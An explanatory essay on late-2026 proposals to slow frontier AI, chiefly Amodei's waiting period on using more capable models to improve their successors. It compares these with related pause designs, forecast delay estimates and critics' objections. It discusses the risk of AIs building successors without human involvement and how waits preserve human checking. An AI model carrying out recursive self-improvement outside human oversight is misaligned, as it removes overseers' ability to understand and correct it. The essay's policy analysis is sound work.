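In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Yudkowsky had given the same reason for a controlled ascent, and Amodei applied it to a whole industry. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. Amodei still rejected a complete stop, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that people can build it safely.

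Amodei's proposed speed limit is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei wanted to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build their successors without human involvement or understanding. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own models, and this wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

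On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Laboratories would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each new threshold. Earlier that month, annawang (2026) had proposed a more detailed waiting period in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. Developers would register a fingerprint of each new version with an auditor, then use that version only for safety testing until the wait was over.

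| Proposal | What starts the pause | What has to stop | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled ascent, 2001 | 50,000 unapproved improvements | The AI's self-improvement | The programmers' approval |
| annawang's design | A version much more capable than the last one cleared | All use inside the company except safety testing | 10 days at first, perhaps rising to 90 |
| Amodei's plan | A much more capable frontier model | Using that model to improve future ones | 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency decides |
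| Anthropic's trial | A model that advances the frontier | The same, at one company | 14 days |
| OpenAI's memo | AI reaches an agreed threshold | Going beyond it | Proof that the safeguards work |

A controlled ascent lasts until people have checked the changes, while a waiting period ends on a fixed date even if testers still don't understand what they've found. Amodei's plan partly compensates by letting the government block a model that poses an unacceptable risk. But a fixed date is harder to dispute, and a company can't shorten the wait by declaring its checks complete.

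The waiting periods also depend on measuring improvement correctly. If a rule applied only to models at least 10% better than the one before, a company could release ten updates, each 9% better than the last, and end up with a model about 2.4 times as good without ever having to wait. The November 11 design avoids this by comparing each version with the last one that completed its wait, so small steps add up. However, it doesn't count improvements to the software around a model, the only kind that the Darwin Gödel Machine made.

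### How much time the waits would buy

A wait before using a new model delays progress by less than its own length, because researchers can carry on with the previous model. If the old model makes research three times as fast as people alone and the new one makes it four times as fast, a 60-day wait loses a quarter of the work the laboratory would have done, which takes 15 days to make up once the new model is available. If the new model makes research 12 times as fast, making up the lost work takes 45 days. A wait therefore delays progress more when each model is a big advance on the last, and the delays add up over several generations.

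The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated these effects with its own model of takeoff. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median delays, assuming that companies keep up the waits throughout takeoff:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
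| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The two sets of results broadly agree, but they aren't independent evidence. Lifland warns that his figures are medians of very wide ranges.

Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Research continues during the delay, so the later training run can presumably use better methods. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals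 training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Both can be right, because a delay can use up much of a company's lead and still barely affect when the technology arrives. Anthropic's stated aim was to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and six weeks of that work could be worth more than the two or three days by which dangerous capabilities are postponed.

### Objections to the plan

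David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that the requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. This argument is reasonable for audits and risk assessments, which may cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. It is weaker against the waiting period, which applies to much more capable frontier models and so mainly slows the leading companies.

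Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that in September Sacks had told the laboratories to slow down on their own if they wanted to, and had argued for disciplining AI through product liability instead of an approval system. Amodei wants to keep liability too, but doesn't think it is enough. The argument from speed supports him, because a lawsuit comes after the harm and a company can't compensate anyone if its mistake kills everyone.

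Other critics consider the plan far too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He supposes that a takeoff might take six more generations of Claude. Six 14-day waits would then add up to only 12 weeks, even if all research stopped each time. Lifland supports waiting periods but thinks that many years of slowdown are necessary, which would probably require an agreement with China. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts without argument that good choices can make the risks very small.

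Some people doubt that there is anything to slow down. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, who wrote that the big companies were "jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train". If progress were about to stall, that would be a good reason not to pause today, but a rule that applied only to much more capable models would then impose almost no burden.

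### What a pause can achieve

In a slow takeoff, people already have time to study each model, so a pause of two or three months adds only a little. It can still be useful if competition would otherwise push companies to skip testing. It also sets a company back only slightly. If ability doubles once a year, a company that stops for 60 days while a rival carries on falls behind by about 12%.

In a fast takeoff, the same pause could allow some human checking where there would otherwise be none. With a 60-day wait, new models could help build their successors at most six times a year, even if the AIs could otherwise finish a round of improvement in a day. This minimum time between generations rules out singular growth through new models, though each round could still bring a very large gain. But a company that paused alone would fall much further behind. If ability doubled every week, its rival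 would be about 380 times as capable after 60 days. Few companies would accept that voluntarily, so a pause in a fast takeoff needs rules that bind every serious competitor and are in force before the takeoff starts. By early December 2026, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen had no new laws to report.

A longer halt has another drawback if it stops training but not chip production. Yudkowsky warned in 2001 that the later AI arrives, the more computing power will be available to it and the faster takeoff will be. If the supply of AI chips kept growing at its recent rate through a one-year halt, developers would restart with more than three times as much computing power as when they stopped. They would need to have learned enough in that year to handle the faster progress that followed.
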